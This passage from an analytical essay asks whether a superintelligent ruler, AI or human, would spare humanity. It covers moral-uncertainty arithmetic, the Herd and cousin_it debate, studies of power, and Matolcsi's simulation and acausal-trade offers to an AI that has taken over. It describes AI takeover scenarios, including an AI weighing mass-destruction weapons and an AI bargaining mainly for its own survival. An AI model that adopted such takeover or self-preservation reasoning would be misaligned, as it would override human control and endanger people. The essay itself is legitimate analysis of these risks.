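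Such rights would protect living people better than they would protect the species. A ruler could let everyone live a long and pleasant life but prevent them from having children, so that humanity died out without anyone being killed. This would violate reproductive liberty, but Shulman and Bostrom note that human societies would probably restrict births if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. The ruler might justify the ban to itself on the same principle. Requiring consent would not stop a ruler that could persuade people of nearly anything.

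An AI that respected rights and consent would be unlikely to seize power, so a takeover by force is evidence that the AI either doesn't recognise these rights or isn't moved by them. The evidence is weaker if people handed over power willingly, or if the AI took it to prevent a war that would have killed more people.

Other theories give priority to people who already exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On this view, a ruler has no duty to create digital minds and must not create them if they would harm people now alive. But Shulman and Bostrom warn that this protection disappears once the digital minds exist, because they are then existing people too. In its strict form, the view also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, so most people would reject that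 form.

A moral theory that counts only existing beings has another weakness when the ruler is an AI. The ruler already exists, and it could use any amount of extra hardware to think faster, packing thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. If it were conscious, it could be a super-beneficiary itself, and the theory might then imply that it should keep everything.

People might answer that a community is entitled to favour its own members, as states do when they spend more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom urge caution because people have often used such arguments to justify oppression. An AI could also use the argument to justify putting other AIs first.

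### A ruler that is not sure

A superintelligence might remain unsure which moral theory is correct. Suppose it gives total utilitarianism a 99% chance and gives a 1% chance to a theory on which wiping out humanity is a terrible wrong. Let p be the probability of the second theory, v the badness of human extinction on that theory, measured as a share of the value of the whole reachable universe, and c the share that the ruler would lose by sparing the Earth. If the ruler maximises expected moral value, it spares people when

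p × v > (1 − p) × c

If p is 1% and c is 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, the figure for a month's delay, the ruler spares people if v is greater than about 1.7 × 10⁻⁹, meaning that their extinction would be worse than losing about two billionths of the universe.

The answer then depends on how the ruler compares the two theories, which it might do by counting lives. Starlight in the reachable universe could power about 5 × 10⁴⁶ of the minds in the earlier example, so eight billion deaths would be a loss of about 10⁻³⁷ of that total. Even if killing somebody were a million times worse than failing to create somebody, v would be only about 10⁻³¹, and the ruler would let humanity die.

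The ruler might instead give both theories equal influence by treating the gap between the worst and best outcomes as the same size in each. If human extinction is the worst outcome on the second theory, v is 1, and the ruler spares people by a margin of about 600 million. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that the answer depends on how a mind handles its uncertainty. They find it more plausible that the mind should set aside some resources for existing humans, even if it thinks using everything for super-beneficiaries would probably be better.

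Uncertainty is a fragile protection, though, because the hopeful argument relies on a superintelligence being extremely good at finding moral truth. If total utilitarianism turned out to be true, the superintelligence would discover this and lose the doubt that had kept people alive.

### Two million galaxies for humans

Even slight moral uncertainty could be enough for a ruler to compromise, because compromise would use so few resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. The last option would be about 99.99% as good as possible for a total utilitarian. They think it might also be more than 90% as good as possible from an ordinary human point of view, because the total would be so large. For example, 0.01% of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord considers reachable is two million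 galaxies.

In a Forethought example with a smaller human share, people with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia and total utilitarians take all the other galaxies.

| What humans get | For a total utilitarian, as a share of the best possible | From an ordinary human point of view |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Under 1%, if digital minds are 120 times as efficient | Best possible |
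| Two million galaxies | 99.99% | Perhaps over 90% of the best possible |
| The Milky Way | 99.999999995% | Close to the best possible, on Forethought's example |
| Nothing | 100% | Extinction |

Humans would survive under almost any mixture of moral views that gave them more than a negligible weight. The exception is a ruler that is completely certain of utilitarianism and has nobody to bargain with, which would still choose the bottom row to gain the last five billionths of a percent.

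Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe such a future than to stop one side from overriding the other's interests later. They suggest, among other things, creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement and will build successors that want the same. They ask whether it is wrong to engineer a mind's preferences so that it agrees, as many people would think it wrong to do to children. In defence of protecting humans, they point out that people already see nothing wrong in supporting minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

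This arrangement would be more likely to give people comfortable lives than power. A ruler that trusted its own moral judgement above ours might think it kinder to make our decisions for us. Even the protected galaxy would remain under its control.

### Whether reflective minds would agree

People would have less to fear if every careful thinker ended up with the same values and those values were kind. Forethought reports that a surprising number of draft readers of its essay believed something like this, thinking that even a global dictator would, under the right conditions, work out what makes the future valuable and pursue it.

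The essay rejects this view. To reach the best future in this way, people would have to want to do whatever is best, even if it turned out to be something they now dislike. Most people instead want particular things, such as helping the poor or supporting a friend, and would still want them if a philosopher proved that something else was better.

Present agreement is also poor evidence of future agreement. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but these help with almost any goal. Once everybody has plenty of both, someone who wants to maximise pleasure and someone who wants to satisfy as many preferences as possible will start to want different worlds. Similarly, two people who set off from the same place will be close together after ten metres but may be far apart after 100 miles.

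Forethought doubts that past moral progress would continue on its own, because much of it happened when mistreated groups protested, went on strike and won others over. Chickens can't do any of this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. The remaining humans would be somewhere between those groups and chickens. They could explain exactly what was wrong, but a strike would achieve nothing against a ruler that didn't need their work.

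The essay then considers the two main views of morality. If moral truths exist, minds are more likely to end up with the same beliefs, but the truth may well seem weird or even alien to people, who might not want to act on it. If no moral truths exist, there is little reason to expect minds with different starting points to reach the same conclusions. Even two convinced utilitarians would converge only if they agreed on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. An AI might begin its reflection much further from us than any human does.

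This is a strong case against expecting agreement about the best possible future, which Forethought believes is a narrow target. Human survival is a much easier target. Two minds could disagree about what to do with every other galaxy and still agree that the people already living in ours should be left alone. The hopeful argument needs only that much agreement, although strict utilitarians would reject even that.

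Forethought puts more hope in trade between people with different values than in everyone coming to agree. Trade needs only a minority who want what is good, perhaps as few as one in a million, but the essay counts people according to the power they hold, and under a singleton the remaining humans hold none. If several people or AIs share the ruler's power, one of them could bargain on humanity's behalf. If the ruler is a single mind, the bargaining would have to take place among its own values, at least one of which would already have to favour humans.

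## A human ruler with superintelligent advisers

A human ruler would very probably start with at least one value that favours other people. An obedient superintelligence could also give that ruler better advice than any monarch or president has had. In August 2026 Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, and the pseudonymous author cousin_it published a debate on the forum LessWrong about how such a ruler would behave. They had exchanged private drafts for about a month, revising their arguments in response to each other over roughly ten rounds, and still disagreed at the end.

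Both would prefer that nobody build a superintelligence that simply obeys. They also argued about whether spreading powerful AI among many people would be safer, but that is no longer an option once a singleton exists.

### Herd's secure ruler

In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd argues that most historical cruelty came from insecurity, bad information and competition for wealth, and that an obedient superintelligence would remove all three. Kings who lost their thrones often risked torture and death for themselves and their families. Dictators heard what their officials thought they wanted to hear. A Soviet party chief assured Khrushchev that he could triple his region's meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congolese for rubber. Herd expects that a ruler with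 a superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, would know what was happening, and could become richer without taking anything from anyone.

Herd's second step is about character. He thinks the vast majority of people are "basically good", meaning they wish others well more than they wish them ill. He also thinks circumstances shape character more than we usually assume, so "secure power probably purifies". The ruler would have centuries to reflect. Critics would call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and he would almost certainly ask his adviser whether they had a point. Herd expects most rulers to eventually give people roughly what they want while keeping a great deal for their own projects.

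Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1 to 10%. He writes that he has spent limited time on the subject and that these guesses are as unreliable as the intuitions he criticises. The two ranges leave almost no probability for a mediocre future, which he thinks a ruler would eventually get bored with.

"Good" here means that the people living in that future would mostly approve of it. They would survive and live well, but nobody except the ruler would have a guaranteed say. Herd jokes that everyone might have to celebrate the ruler's festival every year for a millennium. He expects the ruler not to bind himself to any fixed plan, because that would mean giving up freedom. For the same reason, the ruler would not grant other people a vote he could not take back.

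The lower estimate depends heavily on who wins power. Herd thinks that thoroughly sadistic people make up less than 1% of humanity but that malevolent people are over-represented among the powerful. If malevolent people were 1% of the population and ten times as likely as anyone else to gain absolute power, they would make up about 9% of absolute rulers. If they were thirty times as likely, they would make up 23%. One reader objected that viciousness helps people win power. Herd answered that people also win it by seeming trustworthy, which is true, but some malevolent people are good at that.

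### cousin_it's case

cousin_it starts from the same king. Leopold II was good to Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, so his character can't explain the difference. cousin_it attributes it to the size of the power gap, which would be far larger under a superintelligent ruler. Herd's explanation is the rubber. The example fits both, because Leopold had more power over the Congolese and also more to gain from abusing them.

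cousin_it accepts that a ruler with robots would not need to exploit anyone, and offers a closer parallel. The early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans, and they fared terribly. Herd replies that settlers wanted their land. A singleton could find land elsewhere, but cousin_it's next argument doesn't depend on scarcity at all. Like the AI that Soares imagines, a ruler with plenty to spare might prefer creatures of his own design to humans as we are, or keep the people he liked and discard the rest.

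A well-meaning ruler could be dangerous too. He might force gay people into conversion therapy or try to remake everyone as a "New Soviet Man", the ideal citizen of Soviet propaganda. His victims would survive, and he might sincerely believe he had improved their lives.

cousin_it doesn't expect the adviser to prevent this, because rulers have always wanted yes-men. As evidence he cites the US government's demand that the AI company Anthropic not let its models restrict what the government does with them. On his view the ruler would choose an adviser that never second-guesses him, then drift into a world of his own in which other people seem less and less real.

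### Whether the ruler would ask

The most detailed objection in the discussion came from a reader who thought comfort would make the ruler complacent. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, but nothing need ever go wrong for this ruler. The reader compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and whose mind matures only on request, and who couldn't be counted on to grow into a wise adult.

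The same reader pointed out that Herd seems to give the ruler a small constant chance, each day, of asking for help to become wiser. Patience would then be enough. With a chance of one in ten thousand per day, a ruler would have a 97% chance of asking within a century. But he might first make some other request that ends the process, such as asking never to feel doubt again. If ε is the daily chance of the wise request and η the daily chance of one that rules it out, the wise request comes first with probability

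ε / (ε + η)

If η is nine times ε, that probability is 10%, and a longer reign doesn't raise it. So the centuries that Herd counts on help only if the ruler is unlikely to close his own mind during that time.

How the adviser frames its advice matters too. An AI might gently point out contradictions in what the ruler says, or it might tell him, truthfully, that he would be happier if he took up Confucianism, Christianity or an ideology the AI had designed for him. Both would be good advice in some sense, but they would lead to very different worlds.

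Herd answered that his argument doesn't require the ruler's values to change, because an ordinary person who cares about others even slightly more than he wishes them harm could just tell the superintelligence to make people's lives better. This is easier to defend than the claim about purification, but less reassuring. His essay says that long-term outcomes are unlikely to depend on the values a ruler starts with, but if those values don't change, the outcomes depend on almost nothing else.

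Flattery is the other weak point. Herd thinks a superintelligence is unlikely to flatter anyone by accident, because telling truth from wishful thinking is part of what would make it so capable. The ruler would have to order the flattery and would remember doing so. But Herd concedes in a footnote that leaders tend to collect flatterers, double down on bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that this will lead them to explicitly tell their AI to flatter them.

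A ruler might not even need to order the adviser to lie. Another reader imagined a good person who would never allow torture but would provide "incentives" for bad people to reform, and who would ask the AI to rephrase the plan until it felt right. The AI could do this using only true facts. This seems more likely than a ruler demanding lies, because people already ask friends and lawyers for this kind of help.

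Other readers doubted that security would remove the wants that lead to abuse. Many people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might reshape a whole culture to keep its admiration. A commenter on Herd's longer essay noted that men who raped out of sexual desire would still have that desire. Superintelligence could make food and palaces plentiful, but sex, praise and obedience come from other people. Herd thinks a ruler who wasn't a sadist would want partners and admirers who really liked him.

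A person's goodwill also doesn't cover everyone equally. In *Alignment to Evil*, an earlier LessWrong discussion of the same argument, one participant says that people can feel strong empathy for those inside their moral circle and enjoy the suffering of those outside it. The balance between empathy and sadism would then matter less than where the ruler draws the circle, and an authoritarian has many enemies to leave out. Participants also discussed a survey in which a tenth of people said they would create a hell with eternal suffering. Another participant suspected the respondents were joking, since the figure was about the same in the United States, Britain and Pakistan.

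### What experiments on power have found

Psychologists often study power by making people feel powerful for a few minutes, for instance by asking them to recall being in charge, and then watching how they treat others. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers with 14,871 participants. Feeling powerful had no significant effect on helpful behaviour overall. In one model, the average effect was −0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.28 to 0.10). The effect varied with how visible the behaviour was to other people and with the kind of appeal, but not with age, sex or culture. This is evidence against both the saying that power corrupts and the idea that feeling powerful improves people.

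A single experiment can be misleading here. In *When those who know do share*, researchers counted how many pieces of important private information people passed on. When instructions mentioned only the task, people with little power shared 1.71 pieces on average in the first experiment (127 participants), and those with a lot shared 0.80. The gap shrank in the second experiment (1.62 against 1.15) and the third (1.71 against 1.37). When participants had a goal for their group instead, the powerful shared about as much as everyone else.

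That fits an idea that *Out of Control!?* (2015) describes in its review of earlier work. Many studies had suggested that power makes people more selfish and less empathetic, but later ones suggested that it amplifies people's existing inclinations. In one of the later studies, powerful people behaved more antisocially when thinking about themselves as individuals than when thinking about their relations with others. If power amplifies character, Herd's view is right for kind rulers and cousin_it's is right for the others.

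Some findings support Herd more directly. *Paths to the Light and Dark Sides of Human Nature* (Donald, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2021) combined 167 studies with 75,546 participants and found that people who feel free to act on their own choices tend to be more helpful, while people who feel controlled tend to behave worse. Nobody would be less controlled than a singleton's ruler, but these studies measured freedom from pressure, which a person can have without commanding anybody.

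*Gratitude mediates the effects of power on prosociality* (2025) reports an experiment with 199 people in which those given power felt more grateful than those without it, and their gratitude made them more willing to return favours. A ruler whose machines do everything would have few favours from other people to return, so this effect might do little to make the ruler treat them well.

Wealth may be a better stand-in for security than a few minutes of feeling powerful. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a review of more than 1,100 results by Junhui Wu and colleagues. The review found a correlation of about 0.06 between income and helpful behaviour, so income accounts for less than half of one per cent of the differences in how helpful people are. *A 4-study replication of the moderating effects of greed on socioeconomic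 status* re-tested a well-known claim that richer people behave less ethically. In its final study, social class made no difference among undergraduates, but prompting them to think well of greed made them readier to behave unethically. Being well off seems to make people neither much better nor much worse, but the prompting had a measurable effect, and an adviser could prompt a ruler constantly.

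The most worrying experiments are those in which people harm others for no financial gain, such as "joy of destruction" games, where a participant can destroy part of someone else's earnings. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* pooled 95 studies of this and similar games, with 24,086 participants. People harmed others least often in games about cooperation and most often in games that allowed revenge. They did so less often when others were watching, and they treated outsiders worse. In the destruction games, the price of destroying also affected how often people did it. An absolute ruler would lose nothing by being cruel, no observer would have power over him, and most of humanity would be strangers to him.

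No experiment has given anyone secure power over a planet, so Herd can fairly say that these results don't refute him. For the same reason, they can't support his claim that a century of security improves people.

### Whether better information would have helped

Herd writes that in every historical example he has come across, people inflicted suffering mainly for practical reasons. His chief example is late Russian serfdom, where he thinks landowners were greedy far more often than sadistic, and exploited their serfs most when facing ruin. He says everything he knows about the period came from asking two AI models, so the example is weak evidence until a historian has checked it.

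The Holocaust is the obvious reason to doubt that a human ruler with superintelligent advisers would treat people well. The Nazi government kept killing Jewish workers even when its war industries were short of labour, which hurt its own war effort. Its hatred of Jews would have remained even without scarcity.

Famines fit Herd's account better. He argues that bad management under dictators killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, and gives the example of Mao's campaign against sparrows, which eat insects as well as grain. But Mao did get honest advice. In 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a letter criticising the Great Leap Forward, the programme that was causing the famine. Mao dismissed him, and the famine continued for about two more years. A superintelligent adviser would have known far more than Peng and been harder to fool, but Mao rejected Peng's criticism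 because he took it as an attack. Herd would answer that a secure ruler has no reason to feel attacked. This is probably his best argument, since Mao did fear rivals.

cousin_it makes a different comparison. India had famines that killed millions under British rule, and he writes that they stopped at once with independence. That is slightly too strong, because Bihar came close to famine in 1966–67 and historians dispute how many people died, but India has had nothing on the scale of Bengal in 1943. Here a population that gained a say over its government also became much safer. The remaining humans under a singleton would depend on the ruler's interest in their welfare, with no election to revive it.

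### Davidson's comparison with an AI ruler

In an essay he labels a rough research note, Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover. He starts from the claim that AI developers reward their systems for being helpful and honest, whereas evolution favoured selfishness in our ancestors whenever they could get away with it.

A randomly chosen human or AI would probably not seize power, so we have to compare the ones that would. Davidson thinks this selection counts more heavily against AIs, because we know much less about what their values will be. Suppose we score how good each one's values are, and humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those scoring below −1 seize power, the average human usurper scores about −1.5 and the average AI usurper about −2.8, even though the average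 AI has better values than the average human.

Davidson then partly withdraws this view, because whether an agent seizes power depends more on whether it respects laws and other people's freedom than on how good its long-term goals are. An AI takeover would show that training had failed to make the AI cooperative, but would be weaker evidence that its other values were bad.

He expects the contest to select a human ruler with "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and callousness). He agrees with Herd that many people with these traits behave badly because it gets them something, so they might behave better once they had everything. He also thinks humans are more likely than AIs to hurt people out of sadism or revenge.

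Finally, he argues that an AI able to take over would be competent enough to avoid terrible blunders, such as mishandling threats or failing to contain a dangerous new technology. A human ruler would do equally well, but only by following AI advice.

One reader of Davidson's essay objected that almost no competent person wants humanity to die out, while an AI with unpredictable goals might cause extinction without wanting it. A second reader replied that no human has ever been free of the need for other people. Hitler had to keep his inner circle and much of the German population on his side, and this reader thought he might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anybody with beings he preferred, including AIs. The first reader thought that most of what people want, beyond physical comfort, is some response from other humans, and that imitations would not satisfy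 them. The second expected AIs to be funnier, friendlier and more attractive company than people.

Neither of them has evidence about lifelong companionship with such machines. But wanting human company gives a human ruler a reason to keep at least some people alive, which an AI ruler may lack, so people seem more likely to survive under a human. The AI may be less likely to be deliberately cruel, and neither ruler seems likely to share power.

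Davidson's optimism about AI depends on how companies train it. He warns that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks, which reward drives such as making steady progress and using resources well. An AI motivated mainly by those drives might do little that humans would value.

### Advisers as a check on error

Advice helps any ruler who already cares a little about other people. A busy ruler might say he wants people to be all right and then forget about it, and an obedient superintelligence could act on that remark by providing clean air, medicine and enough food for everyone. It could also warn him that his factories were about to overheat the Earth. A superintelligent AI ruler would need less help with facts, but it might keep an older version of itself to report whether its goals had shifted.

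Several advisers are better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of nine advisers answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong with probability

Σ C(9, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 5 to 9

which is about 2%. If the nine are copies with identical errors, they all fail together and the majority is wrong 20% of the time. Between these extremes, suppose that on some questions all nine share the same blind spot and give the same answer.

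| Share of questions on which all nine answer alike | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| One in ten | 4% |
| Half | 11% |
| All | 20% |

Voting can also make errors more likely. If nine advisers have all absorbed the same mistaken idea about what people want, and each is independently wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 73% of the time.

For irreversible decisions, such as altering everyone's brain, the ruler could require more than a simple majority. If seven of the nine independent advisers had to approve, a harmful plan would pass about three times in 10,000 and a good plan 74% of the time. Nine copies of one adviser would still approve a harmful plan 20% of the time.

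Independent advisers would probably have to come from different developers and learn from different data. A ruler has a strong reason to prefer copies of one adviser, even though they are worse for everyone else, because each superintelligence that thinks differently is a possible rival or a tool that a rival could capture.

Advisers also can't correct indifference, because an accurate forecast of people's deaths will change the plans only of a ruler who minds.

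### Who could make a ruler listen

No court, parliament or army could force a singleton's ruler to take advice. *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy* argues that this would be true whether a dictatorship or a democracy built the first superintelligence. In an interview that Qureshi published, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar says it isn't clear that checks and balances, which evolved over centuries to work at human speed, will carry over to huge, fast AI workforces.

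An obedient adviser is safe for the ruler but leaves everyone else without protection from him. The adviser could try to persuade him to treat people well, and a superintelligence might be very good at persuasion. But if it could make the ruler do what it thought right, it would be the real ruler, and people's safety would again depend on the AI's values.

People could do more before anyone holds absolute power. Developers could build a system that refuses certain orders no matter who gives them, or one that warns its owner and waits before doing anything irreversible that the owner doesn't understand. One reader of the debate wanted the public to choose such restrictions democratically and suggested, half seriously, putting the servers on the Moon so that nobody could tamper with them. These restrictions would work only if the first ruler could not order them removed.

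Several people could also share control. Herd thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, and safer still if it took direction from the public. If each of five co-rulers had a 5% chance of being malevolent, independently of the others, the chance of a malevolent majority would be about 0.1%. Like the nine advisers, though, co-rulers might not be independent, since one ambitious founder could choose the other four. Herd adds that the superintelligence must be built so that no member can gain from a power struggle. Otherwise the group might not last. Stalin shared power with other Soviet leaders after Lenin's death, then took it from them.

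## Whether other civilisations or simulators could give it a reason

Nobody on Earth could force a singleton's ruler to treat people well, but somebody elsewhere might reward it for doing so. Aliens it meets during its expansion might want living humans. The ruler might suspect that its world is a simulation run by someone who rewards mercy. Or it might cooperate with distant agents it can never contact, including humans who kept control of their own AI. Even a ruler that cared nothing for people could act on any of these reasons. If treating people well delayed its expansion by a month, it would need to expect a reward worth more than one part in 60 billion of everything it could reach to make up for the delay.

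### Selling humans to aliens

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, reasons that expansionist aliens, the potential buyers, are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common they would already have conquered the Earth. A patient ruler could wait tens of millions of years for a sale. If it thought it had a 10% chance of ever meeting a buyer, it would need to expect a price above two and a half galaxies to make up for the quarter of a galaxy it lost by protecting the Earth.

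But selling recordings of people would take fewer resources than keeping them alive. In the comments beneath *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares calls it plausible that an AI would save people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. The ruler could then scan everyone, keep the recordings and use the Earth as it liked. The people would die, and the aliens might or might not revive them later. Trade would give the ruler a reason to leave people alone only if the buyers insisted on living bodies.

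Another reader asked why aliens would be more likely than the AI itself to want humans in a zoo, and suggested that there may be so many kinds of alien that some would care even if most didn't. General kindness might not be enough, though. A commenter on Redwood Research's notes thinks the buyers would have to mind the absence of humans in particular, so much that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for it.

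### Matolcsi's simulation offer

Matolcsi proposes that humans who succeed in controlling their AI should make an offer to AIs that escape control elsewhere. It would work as follows:

1. In some possible futures, humans build a superintelligence that shares their aims, and they settle a large part of the universe.
2. They run many simulations of societies about to build advanced AI. These are realistic enough to fool an AI that is only just clever enough to take over its world. If computers can't manage this, they use real planets under a fake sky.
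3. When an AI seizes power in a simulation, they watch what it does. It must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes much smarter or starts testing whether its world is real.
4. If it complies, they reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't, they stop it, and the best it can hope for is a server to run on.

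An AI that had really taken over the Earth could not tell whether it was in one of these simulations, so it would have a reason to comply too. Later, as its probes crossed more space than anyone would bother to simulate, it might become confident that its world was real, but by then its code would already forbid it to harm people.

Let q be the probability that the AI is in such a simulation, R the reward for mercy, and C what mercy loses it if its world is real. Inside a simulation mercy loses it nothing, because the planets there aren't real. It therefore spares people if

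qR > (1 − q)C

and the break-even probability is C/(C + R). If mercy means giving up one planet and the reward is ten, break-even is 1/11, or about 9%. An AI that thought the odds were even would gain four and a half planets on average by being merciful.

Ten planets would not make up for a delay, however. If a galaxy has 100 billion stars with a planet each, a month's delay loses 25 billion planets. To accept the offer, the AI would have to think the chance that it was not in a simulation was below about four in ten billion. Matolcsi anticipates this and suggests that the simulators find out how much the AI minds delay, then promise it significantly more than that. He estimates that a year's delay loses no more than one part in 100 million of the reachable universe, allowing for aliens who might settle some of it first. He thinks enough people would give up one part in ten million of humanity's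 resources. That reward is ten times the loss, so the break-even probability of being in a simulation is 1/11 again. If the delay is only a month and the loss is one part in 60 billion, the break-even probability falls to about 1/6,000.

### Why the number of simulations doesn't matter

It might seem that humans could make q as large as they liked by running more simulations. Suppose they keep control in a fraction p of possible worlds, and in each of those they spend a share B of their universe on rewards, divided equally among N simulations. Suppose also that an AI takes over in every other world. If the AI thinks it is equally likely to be any of the copies, then

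q = pN / (pN + 1 − p) and R = B/N

Putting these into the condition for mercy, with c for the share lost to delay, gives

pB > (1 − p)c

The number of simulations, N, cancels out because extra simulations make it more likely that the AI is in one but reduce each reward in proportion. Soares likewise comments beneath Matolcsi's essay that the number of simulations doesn't matter. The result depends on how often humans succeed and how much they then spend.

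| Share of worlds where humans keep control | Share of their universe they must spend to cover a month's delay |
|---|---|
| One half | 2 parts in 100 billion |
| One in a hundred | 2 parts in a billion |
| One in a million | 17 parts in a million |
| One in a billion | 1.7% |
| Fewer than one in 60 billion | More than they have |

Another commenter pointed out that a victorious AI could run simulations of its own to reassure its younger self. Matolcsi answers that running them would be easy, but the AI would also have to offer larger rewards than humanity does, and an AI that values planets linearly wouldn't give up several planets to save one.

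### An AI that mainly wants to survive

The number of simulations does matter to an AI that wants its own survival more than it wants galaxies, because simulators can satisfy it with a server to run on, which takes almost no resources. Matolcsi proposes that simulators offer such an AI a different bargain. They would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a successor that shared human aims and protected the old AI. They would give it a 50% chance of survival if it only spared people, and at most 25% if it harmed people unnecessarily.

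Suppose the AI thinks it is 90% likely to be in a simulation, and that if it isn't, its successor has a 90% chance of protecting it. Handing over power gives it a 99% chance of surviving, only sparing people gives it 55%, and harming them gives it at most 32.5%. This is one of the few arguments that a ruler that cares nothing for humans might give them back control of their future. But Matolcsi admits he doesn't know whether such an AI would prefer this to conquering the universe, simulating its own early existence many times and granting every copy eternal life.

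Soares objects that rewarding or switching off copies of an AI to influence it amounts to a threat, and that sensible agents ignore threats because giving in invites more. Matolcsi replies that even the uncooperative AIs would be better off than if nobody had created them.

The offer might appeal strongly to a human ruler, since most people would rather live for ever than own another galaxy, but he would have some reason to think his world was real. Matolcsi wants the simulated people to be either actors or puppets without consciousness, so that nobody suffers, and the ruler would know that he was conscious. This evidence would be weaker if simulators were willing to create conscious people and compensate them with a happy afterlife, which Matolcsi also considers.

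### What the offer would buy

Matolcsi would reward a superintelligence with planets according to how it treats humans. He would give it ten for leaving humans alone, with a deduction for each person killed in the takeover. It would get two for permanently leaving some human population alive and free, or for killing everybody but continuing them as uploads. He would add ten more for improvements to the Earth that he approved of and its inhabitants didn't really mind.

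Under the basic offer, people would keep their lives and run their own affairs on one planet, and the AI would take the rest of the universe. The offer would do little to protect people during the takeover. Losing a few planets would matter much less to an AI than a slightly better chance of winning everything, so Matolcsi expects that an AI would still use weapons of mass destruction if they helped it win.

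He lists other ways the plan could fail. There might be so many possible simulators with different wishes that the AI can't guess what they want. Its goals might be so horrible that it would be wrong to give it ten planets. Or it might refuse to give up a planet in front of it for a reward from beings it has never seen, as many shrewd people would.

### Bargains without contact

The simulations may not be necessary. Suppose two copies of a program are in separate rooms, each with a button that takes 1 point from the copy that presses it and gives 10 to the other. Neither can make the other press, but they run the same code and will do the same thing, so either both press and gain 9 points each or neither gains anything. Acausal trade extends this idea to agents who are not identical but can predict each other well.

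A ruling AI could make a deal with humans who kept control of their own AI. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, every possible outcome of a chance event happens in some branch of reality. Humans might keep control in some branches, and they could agree to make some paperclips for an AI in another branch that wants paperclips, if it spares the humans there. Both sides could gain, because humans value extra resources less the more they already have. Bostrom (2024) observes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred.

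Paul Christiano thinks arguments of this sort are quite strong when so little is at stake. In his comments on *But why would the AI kill us?* he adds that a looser form of cooperation would also be enough. In this form, an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Such an agent might care a tiny bit about anything that matters greatly to any evolved civilisation. Soares replied that this had seemed like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he looked at it closely.

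In an earlier essay on decision theory, Soares complained more generally that people mistake a capacity for cooperation for friendliness. An AI that wants paperclips cooperates only when this gets it more paperclips. If humans would have built it whether or not it was going to be kind, it gains nothing from them by being kind. It could gain only from someone who would notice its kindness and reward it.

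### Whether anyone would pay

Soares doubts that successful humans would want to give up planets to save an Earth. They could use those planets to make their own world better, and he guesses that one big universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones. Matolcsi finds this baffling. He writes that many people would give up a few planets to save an Earth, and that anyone who warns parents that AI will kill their children, but wouldn't give up a billionth of the future to prevent it, should admit that the children are an afterthought.

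Matolcsi himself intends to honour the offer, and wants to bind his future self, who will no longer be afraid. One commenter compared this to a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi thinks a rich adult would probably keep such a vow if it took only one part in a hundred million of his money. The commenter answered that future people might value each extra planet as much as the last, so even that fraction would matter to them. Doubt about whether they will keep the promise doesn't make the offer worthless, because an AI that gave them a 50% chance of keeping it would just count what they promised at half its value.

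Soares's other objection is harder to answer. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of success may think that humans succeed in nearly all branches or in nearly none, without knowing which, rather than in 20% of them. If the outcome is settled that firmly, almost no branch near the worlds where an AI takes over contains survivors who could pay. He calculates that if success needed 75 lucky coin tosses, a chance of about one in 4 × 10²², everything the survivors owned would hardly buy a single star. They could cover a month's delay only if success needed no more than about 36 lucky tosses.

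Another participant argued against Soares from his own career. Small quantum events decades ago determined which child his parents had. If his work lowers the risk of catastrophe by even one part in ten billion, those events must have changed the chance of success by far more than 75 coin tosses would allow. This is a good argument against the figure of 75, but the trade would still be difficult. If humans kept control in only one branch in ten billion, they would have to give up about a sixth of their universe to make up for a month's delay.

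Soares accepts that humans have a better chance in branches that split off decades ago, but those branches would contain different people, who would have many more doomed populations to consider. The people who would care most about us are in the branches most like ours, and nearly all of those branches fail if we do. Soares adds that AIs in other branches would be bidding for the same planets. Distant friends might also find it easier to recreate us in their own computers than to trade with the AI that killed us, and recreating us would not prevent the deaths here.

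Soares withdrew one objection after a private exchange with Matolcsi about a possible bet. He had argued that rescuers couldn't tell which doomed civilisations really existed, so they would waste most of their payments on AIs nobody had built. He came to accept that rescuers could wait until a species in their own region was about to lose control of its AI, and use it as their sample. But he then asked why they would bother with a simulation when they could buy the species from its AI for one star and add a second star as a bonus. He still thinks most such buyers would act on whims, and that people should therefore expect a strange future more than a pleasant one.

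### Whether the AI would reason this way

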